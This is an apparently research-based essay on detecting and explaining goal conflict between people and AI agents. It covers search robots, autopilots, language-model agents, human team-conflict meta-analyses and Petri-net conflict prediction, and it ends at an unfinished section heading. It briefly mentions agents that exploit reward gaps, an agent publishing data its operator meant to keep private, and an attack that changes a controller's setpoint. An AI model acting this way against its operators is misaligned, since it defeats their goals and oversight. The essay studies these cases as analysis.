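# Detecting and explaining goal conflict between people and AI agents in a shared team

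## What counts as goal conflict between people and AI agents in a team?

Goal conflict occurs in a team of people and AI agents when one member's pursuit of its goal prevents another member from achieving theirs. For example, a person steering a search robot remotely may want it to stay and examine a possible target, but the robot's battery is failing and its safety procedure drives it back to base.

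The person in this case is the operator, someone who directs, supervises or works alongside an AI system and can intervene in its work. The robot is the agent, a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without approval of each step. Autopilots and language-model agents also fit this definition. In a language-model agent, a large language model picks the next action, such as clicking a link or running code. Each team member has an objective, which is the ranking of outcomes that best explains its actions, whether or not anyone wrote that ranking down. The robot's objective ranks a safe return above a finished identification, and the operator's does the reverse.

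Team performance is how well the team does its job, measured here by how many targets it identifies and whether the robot comes back. Detection means using plans, actions, messages or bodily measures such as heart rate to establish that a conflict exists. Explanation means telling the team which goals conflict, and why, in a form someone can act on. Lead time is the interval between a warning and the moment performance starts to fall.

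### Conflict and authority

The search-robot case comes from an experiment in Tessier and Dehais (2012), *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*. Their definition treats person and machine alike: X is in conflict with Y if one of Y's goals prevents X from achieving one of its own. Neither has to bear ill will or be aware of the conflict, and the operator may not have noticed that the robot has turned. Aviation psychologists call this situation automation surprise, in which the autopilot does something the crew did not expect, such as disconnecting while nobody is flying by hand. The definition also runs in only one direction, so X can be in conflict with Y even if Y achieves all its goals. It is a little loose if read literally, because a goal prevents nothing unless a person or machine acts on it.

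Many such collisions concern a resource that both members can use, here the robot's steering. For Tessier and Dehais, X has authority over a resource with respect to Y if X can control it to Y's detriment, and this authority comes in three grades. With *access*, X can use the resource to achieve a goal. With *pre-emptability*, X can use it as soon as the need arises, even if that means taking it from Y. With a *control guarantee*, Y cannot take the resource away once X has it. One member gains authority at the other's expense, so if the robot obtains the control guarantee, the operator loses pre-emptability.

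If the operator and the robot have only access to the steering, neither can take it from the other, so each waits until the other lets go. Tessier and Dehais call this cooperation. If both also have pre-emptability, each can take the steering from the other. The operator takes it to keep the camera on the target, then the robot takes it because the safety procedure needs it at once. The operator has still not identified the target and takes the steering back. This exchange can continue without stubbornness on either side, because the rules always let whoever loses control take it back. Meanwhile the battery runs down, which serves neither goal. This is an authority conflict, a goal conflict over a resource that the person and the agent can each take from the other.

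A control guarantee would end the struggle for control without resolving the conflict. If the robot has the guarantee, it gets home but the target stays unidentified. Tessier and Dehais therefore count every arrangement as a potential conflict except access on both sides. That exception seems too generous. If the robot holds the steering and never has reason to release it, an operator who can only wait will wait forever, and by their own definition is in conflict with the robot. Goals can also conflict when nobody contests the controls. For example, a research agent that publishes data its operator meant to keep private has defeated the operator's goal.

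### Observation, interpretation and action

*Alert of the Second Decision-maker* (Wen, 2023), which concerns industrial process control, defines human-AI conflict as any difference in how the operator and the machine observe a variable, interpret it or act on it. Opposed actions can arise in three ways. The two may observe different values, and so interpret the situation differently and act differently. They may observe the same values but interpret them differently. Or one of them may directly provoke a clash of actions. Wen's examples include the Boeing 737 Max crashes, in which a faulty sensor activated an automatic system that pushed the aircraft into a dive and prevented the pilot from pulling up.

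Wen also proposes a measure. Let d be the distance between what the machine reads and what the human reads; with several variables, it is the square root of the summed squared differences. Actions get the same treatment. For interpretations Wen compares the probabilities that each side assigns to the possible descriptions of the situation, while conceding that human cognition makes these hard to know. The risk of the conflict is then

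R = P × S, with S = e^d − 1,

where P, the probability of conflict, climbs from 0 when the two agree exactly to 1 at some maximum distance, and S is the severity. Severity is 0 at d = 0, about 1.7 at d = 1 and about 6.4 at d = 2.

Wen proposes these curves without fitting them to accident data. The formula also doesn't specify units, so a one-metre disagreement about altitude has a severity of 1.7 when measured in metres and about 25.6 when measured in feet. It doesn't account for the stakes either, so a one-degree difference about a harmless tank counts as much as a one-degree difference about a reactor.

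Wen's formula has no term for goals. An operator who works the camera while the robot drives performs different actions from the robot, but this is a division of labour. Two members with opposed objectives may see, understand and do the same things for an hour before they act differently. In Wen's equations, a sensor fault and a human error of equal size also cancel out, so the measured conflict is zero when both parties are wrong in the same way. The division into observation, interpretation and action is a good list of the places where a conflict may appear, but it is a weak test of whether two goals conflict.

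### A formal account from road traffic

*Dynamic Conflict Resolution Using Justification Based Reasoning* (Damm, Fränzle and colleagues, 2019), which concerns autonomous cars, defines conflict in terms of goals. Under this definition, given complete information, A and B are in conflict if A would accomplish its goals if B did what A requests, B would accomplish its goals if A did what B requests, and they cannot both accomplish their goals.

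Real cars lack complete information, so the account depends on what each car believes. In the running example, car A drives towards an obstacle in its lane while car B approaches from behind in the lane to the left. A wants to pull out after B if B is fast, and before B if B is slow. A's radar indicates that B is fast, but its lidar, a laser sensor, indicates that B is slow. A must therefore consider two possible worlds, and it has a "winning strategy" only if some rule for choosing its actions achieves its goals in both. No such rule exists, so A believes it is in a possible conflict.

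Damm and colleagues propose four steps, each of which costs the cars more privacy or more freedom than the one before:

1. The cars share observations. B reports that it is fast, A discards the worlds in which B is slow, and pulling out after B becomes a winning strategy.
2. They share strategies. If B is still far off and might brake, its present speed settles nothing, but a statement that it will not brake does.
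3. They share goals. If B does not disclose its plans, A can ask B to adopt A's goal of B's keeping up its speed, and B may agree.
4. They agree on which goals to sacrifice. Both cars want above all to avoid a collision, B wants to drive fast, and A wants to drive fast and change lanes immediately. They settle on the combination with the highest weight, in which nobody collides, B drives fast and A waits.

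Only the apparent conflicts that remain at the last step meet the three conditions. Those settled earlier were believed conflicts, which information could resolve.

Damm and colleagues' definition and Tessier and Dehais's can give different results for the search robot. Suppose the battery holds enough charge to identify the target and then drive home. Damm and colleagues would find no conflict, because a plan exists that satisfies both members without either sacrificing anything. Tessier and Dehais would still find a conflict for as long as the two keep seizing the steering from each other. The stricter definition is better for judging whether anybody has to give something up. The broader one is more useful for noticing trouble in time, since a team can fail even when a plan that satisfies everyone is available.

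The formal account also requires goals written in a temporal logic, a set of possible worlds, and a numerical weight for every combination of goals. Damm and colleagues tested it with a prototype in a small case study. Few operators could write down even their own weights, and Damm and colleagues acknowledge that the weights would have to reflect ethics and law.

### Mistakes, information, methods and distrust

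When a robot leaves the target, goal conflict is one of at least five possible causes, and they all look the same to an operator watching a screen.

The robot may have made a mistake, for example because its route planner failed. Repeating the task can help distinguish a mistake from a conflicting goal. A random fault sends the robot somewhere different each time, whereas a robot whose objective ranks a safe return first goes home every time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measure this consistency by splitting error into squared bias, the consistent part, and variance, the scatter. They define *error-incoherence* as the share of total error that comes from variance, so 0 means entirely consistent errors and 1 means entirely inconsistent ones. They sampled most questions at least 30 times on models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, and found that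 the models' errors became more incoherent the longer they reasoned or acted. If that holds for newer models, an agent's failures on long tasks will often be accidents. A consistent error does not prove a wrong goal, though, because a battery gauge stuck at five per cent would also send the robot home every time.

In the stuck gauge example, the operator and the robot disagree because they have different information. The operator's display shows sixty per cent and the robot's sensor shows five. Both would stay if they knew the level was sixty and leave if they knew it was five, so the dispute ends once they compare readings, as it did for the two cars after the first step.

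People and agents may also share a goal but disagree about the method. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes miscoordination, where agents fail to cooperate despite having the same goal, from conflict, where their goals differ. Suppose the robot plans to recharge, return and identify the target within the hour, and the operator wants the target identified within the hour by any method. Then any disagreement is only about the method. But if the operator fears that the target will have moved by then, speed is part of the operator's goal, and the disagreement is about goals. Whether a disagreement counts as goal conflict therefore depends on how much detail is included in the description of each member's goal.

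Distrust concerns what the operator expects the robot to do, and it can occur separately from goal conflict. An operator may take the steering from a robot that was about to do exactly what the operator wanted, or trust a robot's competence completely and still object to where it is going. *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (2023) distinguishes conflict from distrust by treating conflict as a possible cause and trust as an effect. The study defines an interaction conflict as an action by the automation that contradicts something the user has recently done or requested, such as switching off a light to save energy when the user has just switched it on. Distrust can also produce a goal conflict, because an operator who distrusts the robot enough to override (stop, undo or replace) everything it does keeps it from reaching any goal.

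### Where conflicts come from

Some conflicts begin with a badly specified objective. Whoever wrote the rule that the robot returns when its battery fails may have forgotten the case where a target is in view. The result is misalignment, a difference between the objective an agent acts on and the one its operator intended. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) readily accept this source of misalignment in *Lessons from a Chimp*, a UK AI Security Institute paper that is otherwise sceptical of claims about AI scheming. They cite a large literature in which systems trained by reward exploit gaps in the reward function or carry a wrong goal into new situations.

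Goals can also conflict because team members have different roles, even when everybody has specified everything correctly. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviews 53 papers with experiments on human-AI teams. The field's usual definition requires a common goal, and Hughes and Habli ask what it means to share a goal with an AI, and whether that goal belongs to the task or to the team. In the robot example, the robot and the operator agree at the team level because both serve the mission, but their roles conflict because the mission needs somebody to protect the equipment and somebody to find targets.

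Priorities also change during the work. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents a first version of the request for each of 165 website tasks. About 60 per cent of the way through, they sent a message that added a requirement, corrected an error or withdrew a detail. After an added requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 met the final request within 30 further actions in about 55 per cent of tasks, and Mistral Large 3 in about 23 per cent. In comparison runs, the agents received only the first request. When that request contained an error, most models almost never satisfied the user's final intent. An agent that keeps working on an outdated request can therefore defeat the user's current goal, even when its original instructions had no fault. Because the comparison runs never included the changed request, we cannot tell from the success rates whether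 agents failed because they did not take up the change or because the task was hard.

*Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (2026) notes that an agent's governing objectives may also change during open-ended work, so agreeing on goals at the start is not enough. Attackers can change them deliberately. Most of the causes Wen lists (sensor faults, cyberattacks, human error and sabotage) corrupt what one side sees, but one of the cyberattacks changes a controller's goal by changing its setpoint, the value it tries to maintain.

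Some agents take orders from several people. In a test scenario from *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026), a chief executive tells an agent to halt the development of a new model and draft an announcement to the company, while an engineer tells it to continue development and post progress updates to a personal blog. Whichever order the agent carries out, it blocks the other person's goal. The scenario tests whether the agent recognises who has authority. Authority decides whose order stands, but it does not resolve the disagreement between the two people.

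### Does a language-model agent have goals?

All of this assumes that an agent has a goal. Few would object to that assumption for a robot with a written safety procedure, but it needs defending for a language model, which produces text and actions by predicting what comes next.

The functional reading identifies goals by what they do. MacDermott and colleagues define a decision as goal-directed towards a measure of success to the extent that it can be predicted well by assuming that it optimises that measure. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) quote this definition in order to criticise it in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. For example, a mouse that heads for the cheese from every starting point in a maze visibly has an interest in the cheese, while one that wanders at random does not. Calling behaviour goal-directed in this sense implies nothing about inner experience. The philosopher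 Chalmers similarly speaks of quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) goes further and concludes that many philosophical accounts of belief and desire imply that language agents have both, although philosophers who tie these states to the specific workings of human psychology may deny that they do.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate a grid to a goal square. When a locked door stood in the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, it still picked up the now useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves headed towards the key. On larger and more cluttered grids it chose the best move less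 often, which may reflect limited ability rather than a weaker goal. Because behaviour leaves such questions open, they also examined the model's internal activations and recovered a coarse map of the agent's and goal's positions. The agent's moves were broadly consistent with that map.

Sceptics doubt that there is a single fact about what an agent's goal is. A mouse going after cheese may want cheese, that piece of cheese, or an end to its hunger. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that behaviour cannot in general decide between coarser and finer descriptions like these, and that a measure of goal-directedness therefore reflects how well a model fits the agent rather than an objective property of the agent. They also looked for goals inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier given only the networks' weights guessed the task no better than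 chance. This result is weaker evidence against Arghal and colleagues than it may seem, because Arghal and colleagues read a language model's activations while it worked on a task. A bigger problem for teams is that the standard formalism treats an agent's success as independent of what other agents decide. Teammates constantly depend on each other, and Rajcic and Søgaard argue that including this dependence in the model makes the calculation intractable.

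Summerfield and colleagues argue that a language model can play many characters, as an actor can play a gangster, and that we learn little about an actor's aims from the character's. They add that many experiments give a model two contradictory goals and then interpret its wavering as intent. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that observers can usually guess an animal's drives (feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating), whereas a language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, so many combinations of the two could explain the same action. Chalmers partly answers the worry about characters by defining the quasi-agent as the entity tied to one conversation's memory, rather than the model itself. This definition fits teams in which an operator works with a particular agent on a particular task.

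The functional reading of goals is enough to start identifying conflict. An agent that has spent the shared budget has blocked its operator's purchase, whether or not it wanted anything. But predicting what an agent will do again raises the sceptics' question of how precisely its goals can be specified. A robot that protects its battery and a robot that follows a rule to return to base when its battery is low behave alike until someone offers a fresh battery in the field. The robot protecting its battery then stays, while the one following the rule still returns to base.

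## Does goal conflict harm a team's work?

In every goal conflict, at least one member fails to achieve a goal, but the team doesn't necessarily do worse. Tessier and Dehais mention the automatic protections that take control from a flight crew when its inputs would carry the aircraft outside its safe limits. The crew and the system then have a goal conflict, and the passengers benefit from it. Similarly, when a search robot drives home against its operator's wishes, the team may miss one target but keep the robot. We therefore have to look at how a conflict affects the work. There is plenty of evidence on this from teams of people, but very little from teams in which a machine's goal really differed from a person's.

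### How conflict turns into loss

Goal conflict harms a team most directly when members undo each other's work, as when the operator and the robot keep taking the steering from each other.

Goal conflict also takes effort away from the job. Tessier and Dehais warn that a flight crew may keep trying to resolve a minor disagreement with the autopilot even when the pilots could fly the aircraft by more direct means. Crews that ignore warning sounds while doing this can crash a working aircraft.

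This effort can cause attentional tunnelling, in which the operator fixates on one task or display so strongly that they miss alarms and other information. French accident investigators, whom Tessier and Dehais cite, blame tunnelling for more than 40 per cent of casualties in light-aircraft crashes, but that figure doesn't show how many of the episodes began with a conflict.

A conflict can also do damage after it has ended, because an operator who has seen the robot abandon a target may start ignoring it. *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?* (Matthews, Cumings and colleagues, 2026) notes that operators commonly settle disagreements with automation by neglect, ignoring the system and relying on their own judgement. This is quick, but the team loses whatever the machine did better than the operator, who never learns when its advice is worth taking.

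### The vicious circle

Tessier and Dehais connect several of these losses in a loop. An unexpected change of plan, such as the robot turning for home, creates an authority conflict because the operator and the robot are now steering for different places. The conflict absorbs the operator's attention until tunnelling sets in. The operator then misses the information that would explain the change, so they misunderstand the situation and are surprised again by the robot's next move.

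The search-robot experiment showed part of this loop. The experimenters triggered the battery failure while each operator was driving the robot by hand, and the screen showed three alarms. The battery icon changed from green to orange, the piloting mode blinked twice as it switched from manual to supervised, and a display read "Back to base". Eye-tracking showed that nine of the 13 operators missed the alarms. They kept trying to identify the target while the robot kept trying to return to base.

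The experiment is good evidence that tunnelling keeps a conflict going, since operators can't give way to a safety procedure they haven't noticed. It is weaker evidence that conflict causes tunnelling. The battery failed when the operators were concentrating hardest on the camera picture, and Tessier and Dehais report no comparison group that saw the same alarms without a conflict over the steering. They also calculated a running index of tunnelling from gaze and heart rate. For one operator who did notice the conflict, the index had already risen from low to high during manual piloting, before the battery failed. It returned to low about ten seconds after the conflict ended. Perhaps the task alone narrowed the operators' attention, and the conflict only made that narrowing harmful. Tessier and Dehais's case for the causal link therefore depends more on earlier flight-simulator studies, in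 which conflicts took up almost all of the operators' attention.

### Conflict in teams of people

Organisational psychologists distinguish *task conflict* (disagreement about the content and goals of the work) from *relationship conflict* (personal friction). Many expected task conflict to help, because members who disagree about the work bring out information that the others lack and are less likely to accept a bad plan unchallenged. Relationship conflict creates anxiety and hostility, which make it harder for people to think about the task.

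*Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction* (De Dreu and Weingart, 2003) pooled the existing studies and found no such benefit. Across 25 samples and 1,726 teams, task conflict had a correlation of −0.23 with team performance (95 per cent confidence interval −0.26 to −0.20), and relationship conflict had a correlation of −0.22. A correlation of −0.23, on a scale where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse relation, accounts for about 5 per cent of the variance in performance between teams.

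Nine years later, *The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict* (de Wit, Greer and Jehn, 2012) analyzed 116 studies covering 8,880 groups. Relationship conflict was still associated with worse results, as was *process conflict*, which is disagreement about how to carry out the work and who should do what. However, the correlation between task conflict and performance was −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.04), which is indistinguishable from zero.

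Yuan, Yin and Sun have since added newer studies in *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*, and the average relation between task conflict and performance is negative again. The averages for relationship conflict, process conflict and *status conflict*, a struggle over rank within the team, are also negative. But the relations for task and relationship conflict vary substantially across settings. National culture, the aspect of performance measured and the choice of conflict questionnaire explain part of the variation.

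These results don't show that conflict always harms a team. The averages are small or moderate and vary widely, so some teams may well have done better because they argued about their work. The studies are also mostly correlational, so poor performance may have caused some of the conflict, since a failing team has more to argue about.

We can learn less about goal conflict from these findings than the label "task conflict" suggests, because the label covers disagreements about both methods and goals. Two engineers who want the same bridge but disagree about the steel are in task conflict, and so are two engineers who want different bridges. Disagreement is expected to help by bringing out useful information. That fits the first pair much better, because the second pair still can't both have their bridge even if they understand each other perfectly. The near-zero figure from 2012 therefore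 doesn't show that conflicts between incompatible goals are harmless.

### Can people have a relationship conflict with a machine?

Matthews and colleagues apply the distinction between task conflict and relationship conflict to AI. They theorize that the type of conflict depends on what the operator thinks the AI is.

An operator who sees the AI as an advanced tool treats a disagreement as a technical matter. Suppose the robot classifies an object as a target and the operator doesn't. Each has weighed several cues, such as shape, heat and position. The Brunswik Lens Model, a standard way of analysing such judgements, lets researchers find which cues the two weighted differently. More data or a better method can then resolve the disagreement.

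An operator who sees the AI as a humanlike teammate may instead take the disagreement as a sign that the robot is unsupportive or has overstepped its role in the team. More data won't settle this kind of dispute, and Matthews and colleagues expect it to require dialogue and trust. They also expect status conflicts, for example when a robot assigns a qualified professional to clean up after it. If operators have to accept a machine's judgement, a task conflict may grow into a relationship conflict, as happens between people.

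Matthews and colleagues call the theory preliminary and the evidence limited. Much of the evidence they cite comes from research on attitudes, which shows that some people dislike robots, that people resist robots in authority and that many see autonomous machines as a threat. Such attitudes could well damage a team's work, but these findings don't measure the damage. In a study closer to actual work, US Air Force fighter pilots flew a simulated mission with an automated teammate, and collaboration improved when the teammate communicated benevolently. Among people, trust predicts cooperation best when personal and group interests diverge most. Matthews and colleagues say that researchers have yet to test whether this holds between people and machines.

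The theory also covers only teams with well-defined high-level goals. It may explain why an operator resents a robot's opinion about a target, but it applies less well to a robot that is pursuing a different goal.

### Why human-AI teams fall short of their best member

Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, write that teams of people and AI "routinely underperform" their best member working alone, and cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone among their evidence. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, reports that meta-analytic results show losses in judgement and decision tasks but gains in content creation.

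Tong traces these losses mainly to misplaced reliance, where people reject good advice from an algorithm or accept bad advice, and to the gradual decline of human skill. The losses shouldn't be attributed to goal conflict, because in a typical decision task the person and the AI both aim at the correct answer.

Amin and colleagues model how people come to reject good advice. They divide decisions into those on which the person feels confident and those on which the person is unsure. A confident person ignores the AI. An unsure person follows it with probability r, where r is 1 minus the share of confident decisions on which the AI disagreed. On the unsure decisions, the team's error rate is then

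r × (AI's error rate) + (1 − r) × (person's error rate).

Suppose the person gets 40 per cent of the unsure decisions wrong and the AI gets 10 per cent wrong. If the AI contradicted the person on 30 per cent of the confident decisions, r is 0.7, and the team gets 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 40 = 19 per cent of the unsure decisions wrong. If the AI had never contradicted the person's confident decisions, the team would get 10 per cent wrong. Trust in this model depends on agreement, not accuracy, so the team does worse even if the AI was right every time it disagreed.

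Amin and colleagues' remedy is to use two AI models, one that agrees with people where they are confident and another that corrects them where they are unsure. In their model of human behaviour, agreeing with confident people does no harm, because those people would have ignored contrary advice anyway. In their tests, using both AI models raised team accuracy by up to 9 per cent compared with an AI trained only for its own accuracy. One test used real data on people's accuracy and confidence but simulated their reactions to the advice, so the result depends on whether people behave as the model assumes.

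A team can disagree constantly, and do much worse because of it, without any goal conflict. A monitor that detected goal conflict by counting disagreements between the person and the AI would raise a false alarm in such a team.

### Giving the AI a different goal

Lee's master's thesis at Arizona State University, *Influence of Goal Alignment on Delegation Decisions to Human and Automated Collaborators* (2024), tested what happens when a collaborator's goal differs from the person's. The 132 participants each played a doctor who could treat only 13 of 20 patients. Each patient had one to five points each for profit, relationship with the patient and severity of illness. Participants had to collect as many points as possible while keeping the relationship total at least ten points above the profit total. They lost a tenth of their score for each point short of that margin.

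After making their own selection, participants received a recommendation from a collaborator, which Lee presented as a human in half the cases and as automation in the other half. Lee had written every recommendation in advance. The aligned collaborators offered the best selection possible under both instructions. The misaligned collaborators also offered a high total, but favoured the wrong kind of points and missed the ten-point margin. Participants saw the point totals but not the patients behind them. They could accept the whole recommendation or keep their own selection.

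| | Aligned goals (66 people) | Misaligned goals (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Found the best selection before meeting the collaborator | 10 | 8 |
| Accepted the collaborator's recommendation | 39 | 0 |
| Ended with the best selection | 44 | 8 |

With automated collaborators alone, 18 participants ended with the best selection when goals matched and 2 when they did not.

The drop from 44 to 8 reflects the misaligned group's lack of good advice, not a decline in its performance. The two groups had done about equally well on their own, and the misaligned group finished exactly where it started. Refusing the recommendation was also the right choice, because accepting it would have brought a penalty.

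This conflict was easy to handle because the totals on the screen showed the mismatch and nothing happened until the participant agreed. When an agent acts without approval of each step, its operator can't refuse a step before it happens, so Lee's result may understate the harm a conflicting agent can do.

### Are shared goals a product of the laboratory?

*Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 133 studies with human participants, describes aligning task goals in human-agent teams as "relatively straightforward", but aligning a team's mission and values as much harder.

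The remark probably stems largely from how researchers set up their experiments. Designers usually configure the agent beforehand, and participants learn the goal from a short written or spoken briefing. Wang and colleagues also included only studies in which people and agents worked towards a shared goal. Their choice follows the field's usual definition of a team, which the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) also cites. *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity* makes some commitment to goal alignment a condition of working together. If researchers select for shared goals, the rarity of goal conflict in their experiments is weak evidence of how often it happens at work.

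Even a careful briefing doesn't always produce a shared goal. In Lee's experiment, 42 of the 132 participants adopted goals of their own, and 38 of those put the severity of illness first. Several explained that they saw the task as a moral judgement in which the sickest patients should always take priority. Those who put severity first scored, on average, about 7 points below the best possible score of 153, though their lower score may have reflected a better result by their own goal. Some of them also had goals that conflicted with those of a collaborator Lee had classed as aligned.

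Work often starts without a briefing. *Goals as First-Class Abstractions in Human-AI Collaboration*, from Microsoft Research, describes the goals of office work as "implicit, unexpressed, or confused with outputs". In *DoubleAgents*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe that users' preferences change and are hard to specify in advance. An operator and an agent can therefore start working towards different goals without either departing from an instruction.

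Anthropic's *What a strong team looks like*, a training page, claims without data that misalignment does more harm in teams with agents because these teams complete tasks faster. This is plausible for actions that nobody can reverse, such as publishing private data, since a faster agent can do more of them before anyone checks. For work that the team can redo, such as a draft report, speed also makes the correction quicker.

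## Can a conflict be found before the team starts work?

An operator who learns of a goal conflict before work starts has options that are no longer available once the aircraft is climbing towards another or the agent has published the private data. In *Conflict prediction in human-machine systems*, a thesis on pilots and autopilots, Pizziol (2013) lists three: redesigning the system, adapting its interface and training its users. All three depend on finding the conflict in something available beforehand, such as the machine's rules, its answers to test questions or its behaviour in a rehearsal.

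### Searching an autopilot's rules

In *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014) look for conflicts in a Petri net, a diagram of the autopilot's rules with two kinds of node. *Places* stand for conditions, such as "the autopilot is holding the aircraft level". *Transitions* stand for changes from one condition to another. Arrows connect places to transitions and transitions to places. A *token* in a place means its condition currently holds. A transition can fire when the places leading into it contain enough tokens and the event attached to it occurs. Firing removes those tokens and puts tokens in the places the transition leads to.

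Pizziol and colleagues use one token for the autopilot's state and another for what the pilot believes that state to be. The researchers assume that pilots know what they have just done, so the belief token moves when the pilot operates the autopilot. Otherwise, it moves only when the pilot perceives a signal that the autopilot has changed state by itself.

Suppose that air traffic control has ordered level flight while the aircraft is close to its maximum speed:

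1. The pilot sets the autopilot to level flight. Both tokens are now in "level".
2. The speed comes within 5 knots of the maximum. The autopilot's speed protection responds by climbing at 1,000 feet per minute, which slows the aircraft.
3. This automatic transition moves the autopilot's token to "climb". The flight display shows the new vertical speed in red, but Pizziol and colleagues assume that the pilot will miss such a poor signal, so the belief token stays in "level".
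4. The net also has a shared transition from "level" to "climb", which moves both tokens together when the pilot orders a climb or notices one. It needs both tokens in "level", and the autopilot's has gone. The shared transition can no longer fire.

A transition in this condition is called *dead*, and it marks the conflict. In the model, the autopilot's state and the pilot's belief can no longer make this change together, but the pilot's buttons still work.

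A program can find a dead transition from the structure of the net alone. To find any moment when the two tokens disagree, it would also need a list of every pair of places that contradict each other, because the labels on the places mean nothing to a program. Somebody would have to write that list, and Pizziol and colleagues consider that hardly possible.

They call the automatic transition *hidden* if the machine gives no signal of it, and *unseen* if the pilot misses the signal. Two variants of the pattern cover other design faults. In one, the autopilot cancels something the pilot has just done without the pilot knowing. In the other, a single action by the pilot changes two settings, but the pilot knows about only one.

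Earlier researchers modelled the pilot's mental picture of the autopilot directly, so they had to assume what pilots wrongly believe. Pizziol and colleagues avoid that assumption but still have to judge which signals a pilot will miss. The climb counts as a conflict in their net only because they judged the red figure too easy to overlook.

### Ten pilots in a simulator

The analysis found three autopilot transitions that were certain to produce a dead transition. Pizziol and colleagues built the autopilot into a flight simulator and recruited ten light-aircraft pilots with between 55 and 12,000 flying hours. They told the pilots to expect abnormal situations. The pilots studied the autopilot's logic until they could recall it at least twice, then trained for an hour, during which they had to explain and recover from each of its abnormal behaviours. The test flight lasted 15 minutes and included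 all three predicted conflicts.

Shortly after take-off, air traffic control ordered the pilots to level off at once because another aircraft was 600 feet above them. The speed protection then made the aircraft climb.

A strong wind briefly pushed the aircraft over its maximum speed near 11,000 feet, where the autopilot should have levelled it, and the autopilot disconnected. The overspeed alarm suppressed the disconnection alarm because the system couldn't sound both, and the aircraft kept climbing.

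Later, during a descent, air traffic control asked for more speed. The speed protection required a climb, but the pilot had set a target altitude below the aircraft. A separate rule for contradictory settings then made the aircraft level off.

| Predicted conflict | Pilots who met it | Noticed it | Solved it | Time to first relevant action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb instead of level flight | 9 | 2 | 1 | 9 seconds (one pilot) |
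| Autopilot disconnects during a climb | 10 | 10 | 7 | 3 to 37 seconds, median 14 (ten pilots) |
| Level flight instead of descent | 9 | 8 | 1 | 25, 27 and 40 seconds (three pilots) |

These figures come from the paper's tables, and its text differs in two places. Seven pilots missed the unordered climb according to the tables, but the number is eight in the abstract and discussion. The difference is probably a pilot whom the table lists as noticing the conflict without acting on it. Eight of the nine pilots noticed the interrupted descent according to the table, but all of them did according to the abstract and discussion.

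One pilot never experienced the unordered climb because he slowed the aircraft in time. Those who didn't notice the climb said afterwards that they had been busy entering instructions into the autopilot. This sounds like attentional tunnelling, although the experiment didn't measure attention. The pilots noticed the disconnection because they were watching the altimeter as the aircraft approached its target altitude. They only had to press the autopilot button to solve it, yet half of them took 18 seconds or more to do anything relevant, so a warning a few seconds ahead would come too late for them. Acting quickly didn't guarantee success either, since two of the three pilots who failed to solve the disconnection had made their first relevant move within 9 seconds.

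During the interrupted descent, one pilot said that he had understood what the autopilot was doing. All the others thought it had broken down.

The experiment gives good evidence that people can fail to solve conflicts predicted from a diagram, even when they have just practised for them. It is a much weaker test of whether the method can pick out the dangerous transitions. Pizziol and colleagues had decided to count their hypothesis as confirmed if some pilots failed to solve a conflict that occurred, and they included no comparison situation that was safe according to the net. An experienced designer might have chosen the same three transitions without a Petri net. Seven of ten pilots solved one of the conflicts, but only one of nine solved each of the other two, and the net did not predict this difference. Some of it may be due to the order of events, which was the same for every pilot,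 or to the heavier workload just after take-off.

Pizziol and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee the method finds every possible conflict. But they claim it raises no false alarms, because every situation it flags may remain unsolved. That claim is hard to refute, since a flagged conflict that nearly every pilot solved would still be one that *may* remain unsolved.

### Are these conflicts of goals or of awareness?

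In an earlier paper, *What the heck is it doing?*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais divide conflicts into three classes and illustrate them with two agents controlling the same aircraft. In a *logical* conflict, the goals contradict each other, as when one agent wants to climb to 6,000 feet and the other wants to descend to 2,000. In a *physical* conflict, the goals are independent but need the same limited resource, as when a climb and a turn both require engine thrust. In a *knowledge* conflict, both agents want to reach 5,000 feet, but one believes the aircraft is at 6,000 and the other believes it is at 4,000.

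They class their own cases as knowledge conflicts. One happened by accident in July 2011, during a test of Ressac, an unmanned helicopter belonging to the French aerospace laboratory Onera. Ressac was flying to its first waypoint when it began to rain, and a safety pilot took manual control to land it. On the way down, he flew over the waypoint. The software recorded it as reached and moved on to the next phase of the plan, but the operators' procedure didn't advance, because it ignored waypoint messages during manual flight. When the rain stopped and the safety pilot handed control back, Ressac set off for the second waypoint. Although everyone was following the same plan as the software, the operators expected Ressac to fly to the first waypoint, thought it had malfunctioned and began to panic.

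The simulator conflicts are more mixed. When the autopilot disconnects, it stops pursuing any goal, so the pilot's only problem is not knowing that nobody is levelling the aircraft. The unordered climb fits Tessier and Dehais's definition of goal conflict, because keeping the speed down prevents the pilot from staying level. It isn't a conflict under Damm and colleagues' stricter definition, because one pilot satisfied both goals by slowing the aircraft.

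The method detects surprises, which may or may not involve incompatible goals. It can also miss a conflict that surprises nobody. Suppose the search robot's operator sees the message "Back to base", understands it and still wants to identify the target. The belief token moves along with the robot's token and no transition goes dead, so the method detects nothing, but the operator and the robot may keep steering against each other.

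The method's use is also limited because someone has to write down all the machine's states and the rules for moving between them. An autopilot has such rules, but a language-model agent chooses its next action from whatever text is in its context, so nobody can list its states in advance.

### Asking the agent test questions

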